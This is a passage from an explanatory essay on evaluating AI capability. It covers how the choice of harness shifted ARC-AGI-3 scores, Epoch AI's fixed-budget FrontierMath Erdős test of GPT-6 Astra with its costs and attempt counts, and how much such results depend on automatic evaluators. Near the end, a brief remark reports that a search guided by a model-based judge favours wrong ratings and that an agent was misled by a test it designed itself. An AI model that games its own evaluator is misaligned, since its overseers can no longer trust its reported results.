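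The choice of harness can make a large difference to a model's score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard harness and maximum effort. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its earlier reasoning, while no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

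Some failures that looked like an inability to learn were therefore failures of memory. The widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent exaggerates the difference between the models, because the two scores came from different harnesses. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent is a fairer measure of progress, and is still very large for six months.

ARC Prize found that on 96 per cent of the levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested, so it did not succeed by trying everything. It wrote down how each game worked as a set of logical rules, in its own shorthand. This is much closer to what the defenders' reply describes than the 2020 winner was, because nobody had given Astra the operations from which to build its solutions.

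The score counts the actions in each game but not the data and computing time used to train the model. A high score therefore shows that a trained model learns new games efficiently, but not that the whole process of producing it was efficient. Chollet's definition would also take account of the experience gained in training.

The games are also much simpler than most tasks people care about. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's warning that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the complexity of the real world. On 28 October 2026, the news site EconoTimes reported the same two scores and noted that they do not establish whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

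### Open problems on a fixed budget

In mathematics, researchers can test models on questions that nobody has answered. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes the problem as simple to explain but mathematically deep.

In *About FrontierMath*, the research organisation Epoch AI calls results like this "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Such a result is better evidence than the argument from exhaustive search in chess, because a machine actually did the work. But one success does not show how often a model succeeds, or how much was spent on attempts that failed. AI companies have disclosed little about either.

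*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that Epoch AI set up with a fixed budget. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that remained unsolved. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in "a high-level journal". Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. It had a collection of mathematics papers but no internet access or human help. It had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

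Of the five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, disproving one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218 and proving another in 16 hours for $247. The whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various setups. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 problems:

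| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The 14 successful attempts cost at most $5,400, so counting only those would understate the cost of the search about fortyfold.

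Repeated attempts helped with three problems and made no difference to the two that Astra solved every time. Astra failed all 172 attempts at the other problems. This does not show that Astra could never solve them, since most received between two and five attempts each. A model with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row one time in eight. But the results suggest that Astra's chance per attempt is small for many of these problems, in which case a high pass@k score (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) would require many attempts.

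The requirement to write proofs in Lean probably makes the models look weaker than they are. The written proof for the 1946 conjecture was 18 pages long, but a version that Lean could check took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an important earlier result. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before it finished translating the argument into Lean. Without Lean, though, mathematicians would have to read every proposed proof, so nobody could run such a test on this scale.

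The solutions may also vary in originality. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper on the test, notes that a solution that combines known results and techniques can still be legitimate research, and that it can be hard to judge how new a solution is. The same is true of much human mathematics. The reply depends instead on the fact that nobody had supplied the proofs and none was in the literature for the models to recall.

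### Research without an automatic evaluator

Almost all of these successes depended on a program that could score the result. A program can determine who won a chess game, check whether a matrix multiplication algorithm gives the correct product, or verify a proof written in Lean. Novikov and colleagues say that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope because it relies on automatic evaluation.

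Writing the evaluator can also take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how experts used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems. They had to state the problem, provide a first program and define the score, and they often realized what they had left out only when they saw the results. Some spent months adjusting goals and scores before the system produced valid solutions. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user also typically provides the evaluator. A critic can fairly call this human help with the search, but it is different from telling the system how to solve the problem.

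One way to reduce that help is to let a language model do some of the scoring. AlphaEvolve can use separate calls to a model to judge qualities such as simplicity, which are hard to define in code. But the search will then favour whatever the judging model rates highly, even when the rating is wrong. The inflated chess ratings show that an agent can be misled by a test it designed itself, even in a game with objective results.

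Some AI research can be evaluated automatically. For example, a program can measure how fast training code runs and check that its output has not changed. AlphaEvolve sped up an important part of Gemini's training code, which reduced the model's overall training time by about 1 per cent. Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups when its models optimise code that trains a small language model. These figures are the company's own, and they only measure improvements to the speed of an existing procedure, which is one part of research.

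The choice of an experiment and the conclusions drawn from it are harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail at such work. Still, the agents finished both projects with no program to check whether the results were good enough, and it took people who knew the subject to recognise that they were not.
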